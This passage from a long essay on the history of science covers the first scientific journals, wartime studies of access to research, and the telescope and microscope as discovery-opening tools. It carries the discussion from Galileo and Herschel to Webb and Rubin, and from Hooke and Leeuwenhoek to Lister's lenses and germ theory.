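Both periodicals nearly failed. The *Journal des Sçavans* lost its licence within three months, after praising a theological tract that offended the pope's envoy, and did not reappear for more than nine months. Oldenburg kept the *Transactions* going through plague, the Great Fire of London and his imprisonment on suspicion of spying. In 1667 he complained that it had earned him at most £40 a year, little more than his rent. After he died in 1677, the journal had five editors or editorial teams in under twenty years. One of them, Hooke, replaced it for about three years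 with a periodical of a different name.

The Royal Society took over the *Transactions* only in 1752. Fyfe, in *Behind the scenes of Philosophical Transactions*, dates the first written referees' reports to the 1830s, and according to the University of St Andrews' *History of Philosophical Transactions*, peer review was systematic by the mid-nineteenth century. The journal spread results from the start but had no regular refereeing for about 170 years, so refereeing can't explain what journals did for science in Newton's lifetime.

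Selection could also delay the sharing of valuable work. The Society filed away some papers instead of publishing them, including J.J. Waterston's on the kinetic theory of gases, which explains the behaviour of a gas by the motion of its particles. His paper stayed in the archive until the physicist Lord Rayleigh came across it.

No one has measured how much the first journals sped up discovery. Counting discoveries before and after they appeared would not isolate their effect, because the Society's weekly meetings had begun only a few years earlier and telescopes and microscopes were improving at the same time. The microscopist Antonie van Leeuwenhoek's letters reached many readers through the *Transactions*, but the discoveries in them also required his lenses. The best evidence on the value of access to other people's results comes from two natural experiments in the twentieth century.

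### Scientists cut off after 1914

The First World War split the leading scientific countries into an Allied camp, including Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used the date stamps on journals in Harvard's library to measure how long they took to arrive. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal arrived 26 days after publication. The delay grew to about 500 days in 1917 and was still about 100 in the early 1920s. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose from 10 days to 27. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926.

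Some fields relied on enemy research much more than others. Of the leading research that American biochemists cited before the war, 32% came from the opposing camp, compared with 6% for American biologists. Both groups experienced the war from the same country, so a gap that opened between them after 1914 probably reflects lost access to enemy research. Iaria and colleagues extended this comparison to 8,734 university scientists in many countries and fields, counting their papers in 160 top journals from 1905 to 1930. Their estimates imply that the biochemists' output fell by 33% relative to the biologists', or about 0.15 papers per person per year. For physicists in Italy, who relied especially on enemy research, the estimated fall was 55% relative to a field that relied only on leading research from its own country.

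The obvious alternative explanations fit the evidence poorly. Scientists kept citing the enemy's pre-war papers, which they would have stopped doing if they had simply refused to cite the enemy. Leaving out chemists, who did most of the weapons work, barely changes the results, and neither does allowing for war deaths or for fighting on a country's own soil.

The loss was larger among scientists who had relied on the very best research. For the same degree of reliance on the enemy camp, output fell about twice as much when "leading" meant the top 1% of papers by later citations as when it meant the top 3%, and the effect was smaller still for the top 5%. This order holds under every set of controls, but the strictest controls reduce the ratio between the first two estimates to about 1.5. The margin of error on the 1% estimate also includes the 3% estimate. It is reasonable to think the best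 papers matter most, but the factor of two is uncertain.

Scientists also lost conferences, visits and conversations when they lost access to journals, and the data cannot separate the effects of these losses. In their summary for LSE's business blog, Iaria and colleagues define access broadly, to include personal contact and the skill of recognising which papers are important.

### Cheap reprints of German books

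During the Second World War, access to some German research became easier. In 1942 the American government seized German-owned copyrights and let American publishers bid for six-month licences to reprint the books. The publishers reproduced the German text unchanged, since most American scientists could read it. Biasi and Moser (2017), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, found that the prices of 283 of these books in chemistry and mathematics fell by 25% on average. Some fell much further; a standard reference work on organic chemistry went from $2,000 to $400 a set (NBER, *Confiscation of German Copyrights Boosted US Math and Science*, 2018).

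To allow for the general growth of American science, Biasi and Moser compared English-language citations, mostly by authors working in the United States, with citations to the same books in other languages. They then made the same comparison for 247 Swiss books, which the programme could not include because Switzerland was neutral, and subtracted the second result from the first. On this measure, English-language citations to the reprinted books rose by an extra 67%.

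The absolute gain was modest. The American Economic Association's *Increasing access to knowledge* (2021) puts it at 0.202 citations per book per year, or about one extra citation per book every five years. Across all 283 books, that is about 57 extra citations a year.

Biasi and Moser also estimate that each 10% cut in price was associated with about 43% more citations. This is hard to square with the average result, because at that rate a 25% cut should have more than doubled citations. Availability also changed along with price. By mid-1941 the United States had banned payments to Germany, and Germany had stopped its publishers from shipping new orders. A library that did not already own a book may have been unable to buy the original at any price, so some of the apparent effect of lower prices is probably due to availability.

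The details support the idea that access was the cause. By 1956 a wide range of American libraries held the reprints, while the Swiss books remained concentrated in a few large collections. In the published version of the paper, Biasi and Moser attribute the gain to scientists at less affluent institutions. Price cuts also had a much larger effect in mathematics than in chemistry. A mathematician could start work with the book, pen and paper, but a chemist also needed a laboratory. Even with libraries and trained readers already in place, the benefits came slowly. Stanford library lending cards show that borrowing of the reprints peaked around 1955, thirteen years after the programme began.

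### From a loss or a price cut to the original gain

We can't use the 33% or the 67% to estimate what science gained from journals after 1665. By 1914 researchers had built their training and projects around foreign journals, so losing them may have hurt more than gaining them first helped. But the loss was only partial. American biochemists still had American journals and received the German ones late, whereas before 1665 nobody had any journals. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

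The 33% is also a gap between scientists who lost access and those who kept it. If editors had room for a fixed number of papers, scientists who kept their access filled some of the space that biochemists and others who lost it left empty, so total output fell by less than the gap would imply.

The reprints are a closer match to the launch of Oldenburg's journal in 1665 because they added access instead of removing it. But they reached a country full of universities, while Oldenburg may have had only a few hundred buyers. Citations are also a weak measure of discovery, since an author with a cheap book at hand may cite it in a paper that would have appeared anyway.

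The two studies give good evidence that access to other people's results raises scientific output, which the history of the 1660s alone could not establish. Journals most plausibly led to a lasting rise in the rate of discovery, because each new generation of researchers benefits for as long as journals continue to publish. Neither study tested whether access makes the rate itself grow faster.

The gain from better access probably also shrinks as access improves. Cutting a delay from 500 days to 26 matters more than cutting it from 26 days to zero, which may be one reason the internet produced no visible jump in research productivity. Iaria and colleagues argue that the main difficulty with access today is picking out the best work from the millions of papers that appear each year. Delivering papers even faster would help little, but a tool that could reliably identify the most important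 1% might still make a large difference.

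## The telescope: what it revealed and when

A journal could report only what somebody had already observed. Before 1609, astronomers could observe only what was visible to the naked eye, and the number of known planets had not changed since antiquity. The telescope is the clearest example of a domain-opening tool. Discoveries made with it are unusually easy to date because observers often recorded the night they first saw a new object.

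### Why a wider lens shows more

A telescope's main lens or mirror focuses light into an image, and a small second lens, the eyepiece, magnifies it. The amount of light collected is proportional to the area of the main lens or mirror, and so to the square of its width, called the aperture. The pupil opens to about 7 mm in the dark. Galileo's telescope of 1609 had an aperture of 15 mm, according to Wikipedia's *List of largest optical telescopes historically*, so it collected more than four times as much light as the eye. A 10-metre mirror collects about two million times as much as the eye.

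Aperture also limits detail. Light spreads slightly as it passes through any opening, so even a perfect lens turns the point of a star into a small disc. Two stars blur together if the angle between them, in radians, is smaller than about

θ = 1.22 λ / D

where λ is the wavelength of the light and D is the aperture. For green light and a 15 mm lens, the limit is about 9 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The naked eye manages about 60. A stronger eyepiece enlarges the blur along with the picture, so finer detail requires a wider lens. On the ground, even that stops helping at around 14 cm, because moving air blurs most images to roughly an arcsecond. Wider telescopes still showed fainter objects, but they gained little in sharpness until the late twentieth century, when engineers put telescopes in space and built mirrors that correct for the air.

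### Seventeen months from patent application to printed book

In October 1608 the Dutch parliament considered a patent application from Hans Lipperhey, a spectacle-maker in Middelburg, for a tube with lenses that made distant things look near. It refused, partly because the device was easy to copy, and a second Dutchman had applied within weeks. News of the invention reached Galileo, then professor of mathematics at Padua, in the summer of 1609. By August he had built a telescope that magnified about eight times, and by the end of the year one that magnified twenty times. On 7 January 1610 he saw three small "stars" in a line beside Jupiter. Within a week he had found a fourth and watched them change places from night to night, as they would if they circled the planet. He published *Sidereus Nuncius* ("Starry Messenger"), the short book that made him famous across Europe, in Venice in March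 1610.

Most of its findings could not have been made with the naked eye. Jupiter's four large moons are bright enough to see without a telescope, but the planet's glare hides them. The Milky Way looks like a continuous glow until a telescope resolves it into stars. Galileo also measured the shadows of mountains on the Moon to estimate their heights. Later in 1610 he saw that Venus goes through phases like the Moon's, which the naked eye cannot make out because Venus is never much more than 60 arcseconds across. Chinese astronomers had recorded large sunspots with the naked eye many centuries earlier, but the telescope made it possible to see small ones and follow them from day to day.

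Other people made several of Galileo's discoveries at nearly the same time. Thomas Harriot in England drew the Moon through a telescope months before Galileo did, and at least four observers in different countries studied sunspots by telescope in 1610 and 1611. That suggests the missing piece had been the telescope. If Galileo had never lived, someone else would probably have reported Jupiter's moons within a year or two.

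Once someone had built a working telescope, the lag was only seventeen months, compared with about ninety years between Gutenberg's press and 1543. But by 1608 spectacle-makers had been grinding lenses for about three centuries, and nobody seems to have used a pair of them to study the sky with any success.

### Nine moons, a gap of 103 years, then four more

The moons of other planets are a convenient test of how discovery followed the telescope, because each is a definite object with a discovery date. JPL's *Planetary Satellite Discovery Circumstances* confirms the dates for Jupiter and Saturn, and the *Timeline of discovery of solar system planets and their natural satellites* gives the dates for Uranus.

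| Date | Observer | Moons found | Telescope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1610 | Galileo | Four of Jupiter's | Lens telescope magnifying 20 times |
| 1655 | Huygens | Titan (Saturn) | Lens telescope about 12 feet long |
| 1671–84 | Cassini | Iapetus, Rhea, Tethys, Dione (Saturn) | Lens telescopes, the longest over 100 feet |
| 1787 | Herschel | Titania, Oberon (Uranus) | Mirror telescope 20 feet long |
| 1789 | Herschel | Enceladus, Mimas (Saturn) | Mirror telescope 40 feet long |

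That makes nine moons from 1610 to 1684, none for the next 103 years, and then four in under three years.

The gap begins where simple lenses reached their limit. Glass bends blue light more than red, so a single lens focuses different colours at different distances and surrounds bright objects with a coloured blur. Seventeenth-century astronomers reduced the blur by using weakly curved lenses, which focus light farther away. To keep the blur as small as the limit set by the aperture, the telescope's length has to grow with the square of the lens's width, so a lens twice as wide needs a telescope four times as long. *The Historical Growth of Telescope Aperture* (Racine, 2003) compiled data on 177 telescopes and found that the apertures of these simple lens telescopes doubled every 25 years in the seventeenth century. Their length was typically 150 times their aperture, so a lens 20 cm across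 needed a telescope 30 metres long, and they became unmanageable. Racine quotes the historian Henry King's remark that after Giovanni Domenico Cassini died in 1712, his successors in Paris could not even see what he had discovered.

Two inventions reduced the blur, but neither helped quickly. The first was a telescope that used a mirror, which reflects all colours to the same focus. Isaac Newton built one in 1668 and showed one to the Royal Society in 1672, with an aperture of about 3 cm according to Discover's *The Cutting-Edge Telescopes On the Horizon*. But the mirrors were made of a metal alloy that tarnished and absorbed much of the light, and makers needed decades to learn how to cast and polish large ones. The second invention paired two kinds of glass whose colour errors cancel, and John Dollond's firm in London sold such lenses from 1758. Glassmakers could not produce large pieces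 of one of the two kinds, so the switch at first cut lens apertures to about a quarter of their previous size.

William Herschel, a musician in England who cast and polished his own mirrors, ended the gap. On 11 January 1787 he saw Titania and Oberon, which are roughly thirty times fainter than Tethys and Dione. He had just removed the small second mirror from his 20-foot telescope and tilted the main one to view its image directly, which saved the light lost in the second reflection. Enceladus and Mimas followed in August and September 1789 with the new 40-foot telescope, as Astronomy's *Sept. 17, 1789* recounts. That telescope had a mirror 1.2 metres wide, but it was clumsy and gave worse images than the 20-foot, which Herschel came to prefer. Racine found that such oversized telescopes, with about twice the aperture of their more productive contemporaries, were common before 1850.

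Changes in the instrument explain this pattern well, but the thirteen moons are weaker evidence than they seem because only four observers found them. Two of Herschel's four moons orbit Uranus, which nobody knew was a planet until he found it in 1781, so nobody had reason to look for them earlier. Fairly large mirrors also existed in the middle of the gap, since the 35 cm mirror in Herschel's 1778 telescope broke a size record that the Scottish maker James Short had held for 28 years. Short made telescopes to sell, while Herschel spent his nights sweeping the sky with his own, which partly explains his discoveries in 1787.

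The right instrument was not always enough for a discovery. Galileo's notes from the winter of 1612–13 record Neptune near Jupiter, but he took it for a star. Astronomers recognised it as a planet only in 1846, after the mathematician Urbain Le Verrier had used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate where to look. They also needed a theory of gravity, and developing one and applying it to the problem took more than two centuries.

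Discoveries have continued to come in bursts with newer technology. JPL's table lists three moons of Jupiter discovered by the Voyager spacecraft in 1979, then none for twenty years. Nearly half of Jupiter's 101 listed moons date from 1999 to 2003, when astronomers searched the sky around the planet with large digital cameras. Some of Saturn's moons appear in images from 2004 but were announced only in 2025. The table now lists 438 moons in all, but this total counts every moon equally, although most of the recent ones are lumps of rock and ice a few kilometres across and Titan is bigger than the planet Mercury.

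### Kepler's laws and what the telescope settled

Johannes Kepler developed the best astronomical theory of Galileo's time without the telescope. He used measurements by Tycho Brahe, who died in 1601, seven years before Lipperhey's application. Tycho had measured the positions of planets with large sighting instruments and the naked eye, usually to within one or two arcminutes (an arcminute is 60 arcseconds). Kepler, his assistant and successor in Prague, used these measurements to work out the orbit of Mars. His best attempt with a circular orbit missed some of Tycho's positions by 8 arcminutes. Earlier observations were reliable only to about 10 arcminutes, so they would not have revealed the error. Kepler trusted Tycho's measurements, gave up the circle, and concluded that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, and that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas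 in equal times. He published both laws in 1609, having done most of the work by 1605.

A large advance came from measuring familiar planets more exactly, over decades, before the telescope was known. The telescope was slow to improve such measurements. Johannes Hevelius in Danzig was still measuring star positions with naked-eye sights in the 1670s. When the Royal Society sent Edmond Halley to check his results in 1679, Halley found them about as good as his own telescopic ones.

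The telescope's first discoveries counted against Ptolemy's system but did not prove Copernicus right. In Ptolemy's system, Venus always stays between the Earth and the Sun, so it should never look nearly full. Galileo saw it nearly full, which ruled that arrangement out. The moons of Jupiter showed that not everything circles the Earth. But Tycho had already proposed a compromise in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a motionless Earth. His system predicts exactly the same phases of Venus as Copernicus's and is also compatible with Jupiter's moons.

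The direct test of the Earth's motion was parallax. If the Earth moves round the Sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year. Tycho had found no shift, which meant either that the Earth stood still or that the stars were enormously far away. Early telescopes made the second explanation harder to accept. They showed stars as discs a few arcseconds wide, and a star that looked that wide from so far away would have to be larger than the Earth's orbit. Giovanni Battista Riccioli, a Jesuit astronomer, made this argument against Copernicus in 1651. Nobody yet understood that the discs were blur produced by the telescopes' small apertures.

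Friedrich Bessel finally measured a star's parallax in 1838, 230 years after the first telescopes. The star, 61 Cygni, shifts by about a third of an arcsecond either way, nearly 200 times smaller than one arcminute. By then almost every astronomer had long accepted that the Earth moves, mainly because Newton's theory of gravity explained Kepler's laws. James Bradley had also detected the Earth's motion in 1728 from a different, larger shift in stars' apparent positions, which he found while looking for parallax.

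### How soon discoveries follow a new technique

The moons and Galileo's book are hand-picked examples. The astronomer Martin Harwit studied discoveries more systematically in *Physicists and astronomy*, a 1981 summary of his book *Cosmic Discovery*. He listed 43 kinds of phenomenon that astronomers consider most important, from comets to pulsars, dated each by its first clear published report, and checked how old the necessary technology was at that point. The large majority of the discoveries made between 1954 and 1979 came within five years of a powerful new technique entering astronomy, and none came from an instrument more than 25 years old.

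In 1860 the German scientists Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen explained how to identify a chemical element from the pattern of bright lines in its light. William Huggins, an English amateur astronomer, and the chemist William Allen Miller then built a device that spread starlight into its colours and fitted it to Huggins's telescope. In August 1864 Huggins pointed the telescope at a bright nebula, one of the cloudy patches that many astronomers took for dense swarms of stars. He saw a few separate lines instead of the continuous band of colour that stars give, which meant that the nebula was glowing gas. Astronomers had observed nebulae through telescopes for generations, but a larger telescope alone would not have shown them what this one was made of.

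Harwit also concluded that a new instrument soon stops yielding major discoveries. Astronomers keep using it to study what they have already found, but further major discoveries usually require at least ten times the sensitivity or sharpness.

There are two reasons to discount the five-year figure somewhat. First, five of the fourteen discoveries after 1954 involved X-rays or gamma rays, which the atmosphere absorbs, so astronomers could not observe them until rockets and satellites carried detectors above it. Those methods were so new that anything they revealed by 1979 had to come soon after their introduction. Second, Harwit counted from when a technique entered astronomy, not when someone invented it, and several techniques had already been in military use for years. The result is still evidence against slow discovery, because astronomers in those decades were also using many old telescopes,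 and none of those telescopes produced an entry on the list.

Not all important discoveries come from large telescopes. The astronomer Virginia Trimble collected counter-examples for a 2008 talk. Cecilia Payne used routine records at Harvard to find that stars are mostly hydrogen, and telescopes with 36-inch mirrors picked up the first visible light from a pulsar.

Harwit's dates also show that discovery sped up overall, although he did not use them this way. Only two of the 43 phenomena, moons (1610) and Saturn's ring (1655), date from the telescope's first 145 years. The next was not discovered until 1754, and this gap overlaps most of the gap in the discovery of moons. There was about one discovery every 27 years from 1608 to 1900, one every four years from 1901 to 1953, and one every two years from 1954 to 1979. NASA's *Historical Perspective* later added about twenty more phenomena to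 the list.

Each instrument therefore seems to have produced a burst of discoveries, and successive instruments raised the overall rate. The number of astronomers and their budgets grew enormously over the same period, so the dates do not show that each astronomer discovered more. Harwit also admits that there is no single correct list of discoveries, and one compiled in 1981 may favour those that were exciting then.

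### Steady improvement and larger facilities

Telescopes improved much more smoothly than discoveries arrived. Racine found that apertures doubled about every 50 years for four centuries, and that changing from lenses to mirrors, or from metal mirrors to glass ones, hardly disturbed the trend. Radio telescopes improved much faster. Ekers (2010), in *Big and Small*, reports that their sensitivity had risen 100,000-fold since 1940 and doubled every three years. These two figures do not quite agree, since doubling every three years until 2009 would have multiplied sensitivity by about eight million. A 100,000-fold rise implies doubling about every four years.

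Steady exponential improvement in instruments need not make discoveries accelerate. If each new batch of discoveries needs an instrument ten times better than the last, the batches arrive at regular intervals. The light-collecting area of visible-light telescopes rose about a millionfold in 400 years, or tenfold every 67 years on average. Radio telescopes improved tenfold about every 14 years. This crude calculation leaves out photography and electronic detectors, but it fits the long gaps between discoveries in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and the frequent discoveries in the decades after 1945.

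According to Ekers, each technology reaches a limit, and exponential growth continues only if another replaces it, as arrays of small dishes replaced ever larger single dishes in the 1980s. Money can also be the limit. Work passes from individuals to institutes, then to national observatories, then to international ones, each with resources the previous one lacked. Ekers plotted ten Nobel-winning discoveries in astronomy by date and found that large facilities mattered more over time. Two researchers with one modest antenna at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey discovered the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang in 1965, while the next Nobel Prize for studying it went to the leaders of a large team with a NASA satellite. Between 1933 and 2000, key discoveries in radio astronomy were also made less and less with single-purpose instruments.

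Ten prizes are a small sample, and Ekers judged the scale of each project subjectively, but his evidence does count against one of Harwit's expectations. Harwit had found that discoverers often built and controlled their own instruments, and he doubted that shared national observatories would suit discovery as well. These observatories have evidently done better than he feared, though they cost more than individuals could afford.

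That price may soon stop telescopes from getting larger. The European Southern Observatory is building a telescope with a mirror 39 metres across, due for completion in 2028, and Scientific American suggests it may be the largest anyone will ever build. Racine's trend for the largest mirrors would put that year's record at about 15 metres.

### The Webb telescope and the Rubin Observatory

The James Webb Space Telescope, which began scientific work in July 2022, fits Harwit's pattern of new capabilities producing quick results. Before Webb, the most distant known galaxy dated from about 400 million years after the Big Bang. By 2024 astronomers using Webb had found one from 300 million years after the Big Bang, and the current record holder, MoM-z14, dates from 280 million years after, according to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *The James Webb Space Telescope has found the most distant galaxy*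 (2026).

Webb opened a domain in the strict sense when it observed the galaxy MoM-z14, which Hubble could not have detected with any amount of observing time. The expansion of the universe has stretched the galaxy's light to more than 15 times its original wavelength, and hydrogen gas absorbed the shorter wavelengths on the way. Almost all the light that reaches us is therefore infrared, with wavelengths longer than 1.8 thousandths of a millimetre, which Hubble's camera cannot detect. Webb also works with other instruments. *James Webb Space Telescope helps detect the most distant Fast Radio Burst* (Lea, 2026) describes how Webb helped astronomers trace a brief flash of radio waves to a source more than twice as far away as the previous record.

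The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile improves on earlier telescopes in how much sky it can survey and how often. Its 8.4-metre mirror is smaller than those of telescopes built in the 1990s, but its camera, the largest digital camera in the world, photographs a very wide patch of sky about every 40 seconds. Its ten-year survey began in June 2026 and will return to each point in the southern sky about 800 times. In six weeks of earlier test surveys, it discovered more than 11,000 asteroids, including 380 objects beyond Neptune, according to UW News' *Rubin Observatory begins landmark 10-year timelapse of night sky* (2026).

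Older telescopes could have found most of those asteroids with enough observing time, so for this purpose Rubin mainly speeds up work, though on a scale that no one would have attempted otherwise. It can send out seven million alerts a night about things that have moved or changed. At one second per alert, a person would need 81 days to get through one night's alerts, so Rubin depends on software to sort them. Software also helps to find objects in the images. Matthew Holman, who works on Rubin's search algorithms for distant moving objects, found a possible dwarf planet beyond Pluto in pictures taken between March and July 2026, according to SLAC's *NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory reveals its first dwarf planet candidate* (2026). If confirmed, it will be among the largest known in that region. Jain's *Rubin Observatory discovers 2 ultra-rare asteroids from the solar system's youth* (2026)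 describes two more finds in Rubin's data, which astronomers reported in November. Both are rare asteroids that trail Neptune in its orbit and may preserve evidence about the early solar system.

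## The microscope: from Hooke and Leeuwenhoek to cell and germ theory

The microscope uses the same kinds of lens as the telescope and appeared soon after it. Galileo noticed that a telescope enlarged nearby objects if he moved its lenses further apart, and by the mid-1620s he had built a microscope based on a design by the Dutch inventor Cornelis Drebbel, according to *A Short History of Plant Light Microscopy*. The microscope is also a domain-opening tool, since bacteria are invisible to the naked eye. The telescope led to famous discoveries within seventeen months, but the microscope took far longer to change biology and medicine. The Dutch draper Antonie van Leeuwenhoek described bacteria in 1676, and another 200 years passed before anyone proved that a particular bacterium caused a disease.

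### Magnification, resolution and blur

A simple microscope is a single strong lens held close to the eye. Its magnification is roughly a comfortable reading distance, 250 mm, divided by the lens's focal length. A glass bead 1.3 mm across has a focal length of about 1 mm, so it magnifies about 250 times. A compound microscope has at least two lenses. The objective, next to the specimen, forms an enlarged image, and the eyepiece magnifies that image again.

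Resolution is the smallest distance at which two points still look separate and, as with telescopes, a stronger eyepiece does not improve it. In 1873 Ernst Abbe, a physicist who worked with the German instrument maker Carl Zeiss, published the limit that applies even to a perfect lens:

d = λ / (2n sin α)

Here d is the smallest distance the lens can resolve and λ is the wavelength of the light. The refractive index n measures how strongly the material between the specimen and the lens bends light (1 for air, about 1.5 for oil), and α is half the angle of the cone of light that the lens takes in. For green light, λ is about 550 nanometres. The best lenses, used with a drop of oil, bring n sin α to about 1.4, so d is 550 / 2.8, or about 200 nanometres. Most bacteria are at least 1,000 nanometres (a thousandth of a millimetre) long, so a good light microscope can show them, but most viruses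 are too small.

Early lenses came nowhere near this limit. Chromatic aberration, the coloured blur that troubled astronomers, affected microscopes too. So did spherical aberration, in which light passing through the edge of a lens focuses closer to the lens than light passing through the middle, blurring the image. Makers reduced both faults by covering the edge of the lens. But as Bracegirdle (1977) explains in *J. J. Lister and the Establishment of Histology*, this also narrowed the cone of light, which reduced α and worsened the resolution. Compound microscopes were worst affected, because the eyepiece magnified the objective's errors and added its own.

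### Hooke's cells and Leeuwenhoek's little animals

Robert Hooke's *Micrographia* (1665) made the microscope famous. It contained large engravings of insects, plants and everyday objects, and the diarist Samuel Pepys called it the most ingenious book he had ever read. In a thin slice of cork, Hooke saw rows of empty boxes, which he named "cells" after the small rooms in a monastery. In *The Body through the Lens*, the historian Foland (2014) tried antique microscopes, and none gave a view as clear as Hooke's engravings. Later microscopists may also have had trouble matching the engravings.

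In the preface, Hooke also explained how to make a simple microscope by melting a thread of glass into a tiny bead, then grinding and polishing it. Such lenses showed more than his compound microscope, but he found them hard on the eyes and rarely used them. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a draper in Delft with no university education, used only single-lens microscopes. Lane writes in *The unseen world* (2015) that *Micrographia* probably inspired him to take up microscopy.

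Leeuwenhoek first mentioned "little animals" in September 1674, after examining cloudy green water from a lake. In October 1676 he sent the Royal Society a long letter about the creatures he had found in rain, well and sea water, and in water he had soaked peppercorns in. He judged that a hundred of the smallest, laid end to end, would not span a coarse grain of sand, and later explained that 80 such grains made an inch. The smallest animals were therefore no more than about 3 micrometres long, the size of a bacterium.

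Oldenburg was wary. He had printed almost all of Leeuwenhoek's earlier letters in the *Philosophical Transactions*, but he printed only three of the twelve that followed the lake-water letter, none about the animals. He published a shortened translation of the 1676 letter in 1677 and asked Leeuwenhoek to disclose his method so others could repeat the work. Leeuwenhoek refused and instead sent statements from eight respectable witnesses, including a minister and a notary.

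The Society then asked the botanist Nehemiah Grew to reproduce the observations, but he failed. Hooke succeeded on his third attempt, showed the animals to the fellows, and published his own method in 1678. The Society elected Leeuwenhoek a fellow in 1680. Lane believes that without Hooke's support people might easily have dismissed Leeuwenhoek as a charlatan. Hooke's replication confirmed the observations, but it depended on one person's exceptional skill and willingness to keep trying.

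### A long lag and a disputed lull

Cell theory came more than 170 years after Hooke named the cells in cork. Matthias Schleiden argued in 1838 that plants are made of cells, and Theodor Schwann extended the idea to animals in 1839. Both thought new cells could form out of fluid. Biologists did not accept until the 1850s that every cell comes from an earlier one. Germ theory, which holds that microbes cause infectious diseases, took longer. In the 1850s and 1860s Louis Pasteur showed that microbes cause fermentation and decay, and in 1876 Robert Koch, a German country doctor, proved that a particular bacterium causes anthrax.

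Some historians explain the delay by a general loss of interest. Hooke complained in a lecture in early 1692 that Leeuwenhoek was almost the only serious user of the microscope left, and that everyone else used it for amusement. Catherine Wilson argues in *The Invisible World* (1995) that early enthusiasts had expected too much. In Foland's summary of her argument, they hoped to see the hidden machinery of nature, but the microscope showed them muscle fibres and sap vessels without showing how they worked. Once microscopists had surveyed the main organs of plants and animals, there seemed little left to do.

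Edward Ruestow, in *The Microscope in the Dutch Republic* (1996), puts more weight on institutions. He argues that the pioneers had no important immediate successors and that the new scientific societies lacked the commitment and training to keep a line of research going. Dutch anatomists turned to other methods, such as injecting wax into blood vessels to trace their paths.

Ratcliff (2009), in *The quest for the invisible*, argues that serious microscopy did not stop. He searched library catalogues and 100 eighteenth-century periodicals and compiled a list of 2,900 titles, including many papers unknown to historians. In his account, researchers could not reliably repeat observations of the smallest things, because only one person at a time could look through a microscope and no two instruments were alike. They therefore turned to seeds and insects, which were visible enough for others to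 check.

Microscopists returned to smaller creatures in the 1740s, after Abraham Trembley reported that a freshwater polyp cut into pieces grew into several complete animals. Later in the century, the Danish naturalist Otto Friedrich Müller named and classified microscopic organisms, which made it easier for researchers to tell whether they were looking at the same species. Ratcliff thinks this work made nineteenth-century microscopy possible and that later microscopists ignored it because they preferred to see themselves as heirs of Leeuwenhoek.

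Ratcliff makes a good case that people were busy with microscopes, though a count of titles has the same weakness as any count of papers. He also agrees that researchers neglected truly invisible organisms after about 1720. Foland, who is sympathetic to his view, concedes that work published in the early eighteenth century hardly matches the output of Hooke's generation. The two sides disagree more about whether to call the period a decline than about what people discovered. Even if Ratcliff is right, all this activity did not quickly lead to cell theory or germ theory.

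### How much the lenses explain

The traditional explanation is that compound microscopes were too poor for serious work until about 1830. In 1823 the French zoologist Henri Milne-Edwards reported that all animal tissues consisted of globules about 1/300 of a millimetre across, but the globules were an optical illusion produced by his lenses.

Makers had already partly corrected chromatic aberration by pairing lenses made of two kinds of glass, as in telescopes, but spherical aberration was harder to remove. Joseph Jackson Lister, a London wine merchant who studied lenses in his spare time, found that each corrected pair has two points on its axis at which spherical aberration almost disappears. With the specimen at one point, the pair forms a sharp image at the other. Lister placed a second pair so that this image fell at one of that pair's two points, which added magnification without adding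 blur.

Lister's *On Some Properties in Achromatic Object-Glasses* (1830) also describes how close others had come. In 1824 the French maker Selligue combined up to four corrected pairs but mounted them with the wrong side facing the specimen, which made the spherical aberration enormous. His Paris rival Chevalier reversed them the next year. In 1827, before announcing his method, Lister used his improved lenses in a study with the physician Thomas Hodgkin. They found fibres where Milne-Edwards had seen globules. According to Bracegirdle, good microscopes were widely on sale by 1840.

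The dates fit cell theory well, but one of Leeuwenhoek's single lenses resolves finer detail than an objective made about 150 years later. In 1981 the biologist Brian Ford found some of Leeuwenhoek's specimens in the Royal Society's library. He photographed them through one of Leeuwenhoek's surviving microscopes and, Lane reports, could make out details smaller than a micrometre. Bracegirdle measured the surviving objective on a microscope made for Lister in 1826 and found that n sin α was 0.16. By Abbe's formula, it cannot resolve details closer together than about 1.7 micrometres. Lister probably owned stronger objectives that are now lost.

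Historians also disagree about how bad the old compound microscopes were. Savile Bradbury tested several in 1966 and found obvious aberration in most, while Jan Deiman concluded in 1992 that aberration did not severely limit what the microscopes could show. Foland could not make out a relative of the plague bacterium under a popular eighteenth-century model, although the instrument may have deteriorated with age. He still writes in his abstract that some microscopes of the period could show bacteria.

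Museum historians differ on how much Lister's lenses mattered. Boris Jardine writes in the Whipple Museum's *The Problems with Lenses, and the 19th-century Solution* that it is unclear how directly they affected discovery. The Science Museum's *The first achromatic microscope made for J.J. Lister by James Smith* credits his lens with persuading scientists to trust the microscope in medical research. The Science Museum's view is more convincing for cell theory, because biologists had to compare many tissues and believe one another's drawings before they could claim that all plants and animals consist of cells. A microscope that many people could buy, use comfortably and trust probably helped them more than a slightly sharper one that only its maker could use well.

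Germ theory is different, because Leeuwenhoek had already seen bacteria and good compound microscopes had been on sale for over thirty years when Koch published his work on anthrax. Leeuwenhoek's secrecy did not help. He refused to teach, and told the philosopher Leibniz that not one person in a thousand was capable of such work. But others did make powerful lenses. Christiaan Huygens, at first a sceptic, visited Leeuwenhoek, ground his own lenses and observed microbes himself, though most of this work stayed unpublished until around 1900. Around 1740 the naturalist Henry Baker examined the microscopes Leeuwenhoek had left to the Royal Society and estimated that they magnified about 160 times. Baker's instrument maker, John Cuff, sold single lenses that Baker said magnified over 400 times. Cuff's lenses may not have shown as much detail, but a shortage of strong lenses cannot explain why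 so little happened for another century.

### Specimens, theories and doubt

Early microscopists also lacked good ways to prepare specimens. Most cells are nearly transparent, and thick tissue blocks the light. According to Bracegirdle, researchers in the 1820s usually teased fresh tissue apart or squashed it until it was thin enough to see through. Dyes that colour some parts of a cell more than others came into general use only after about 1860, and machines for cutting very thin slices spread at about the same time. Schleiden and Schwann developed cell theory without either, so the lack of these techniques does not explain why it came so late. The techniques mattered more for later discoveries. Stains made chromosomes easy to see around 1880, and Koch used a blue dye to find the bacterium that causes tuberculosis in 1882.

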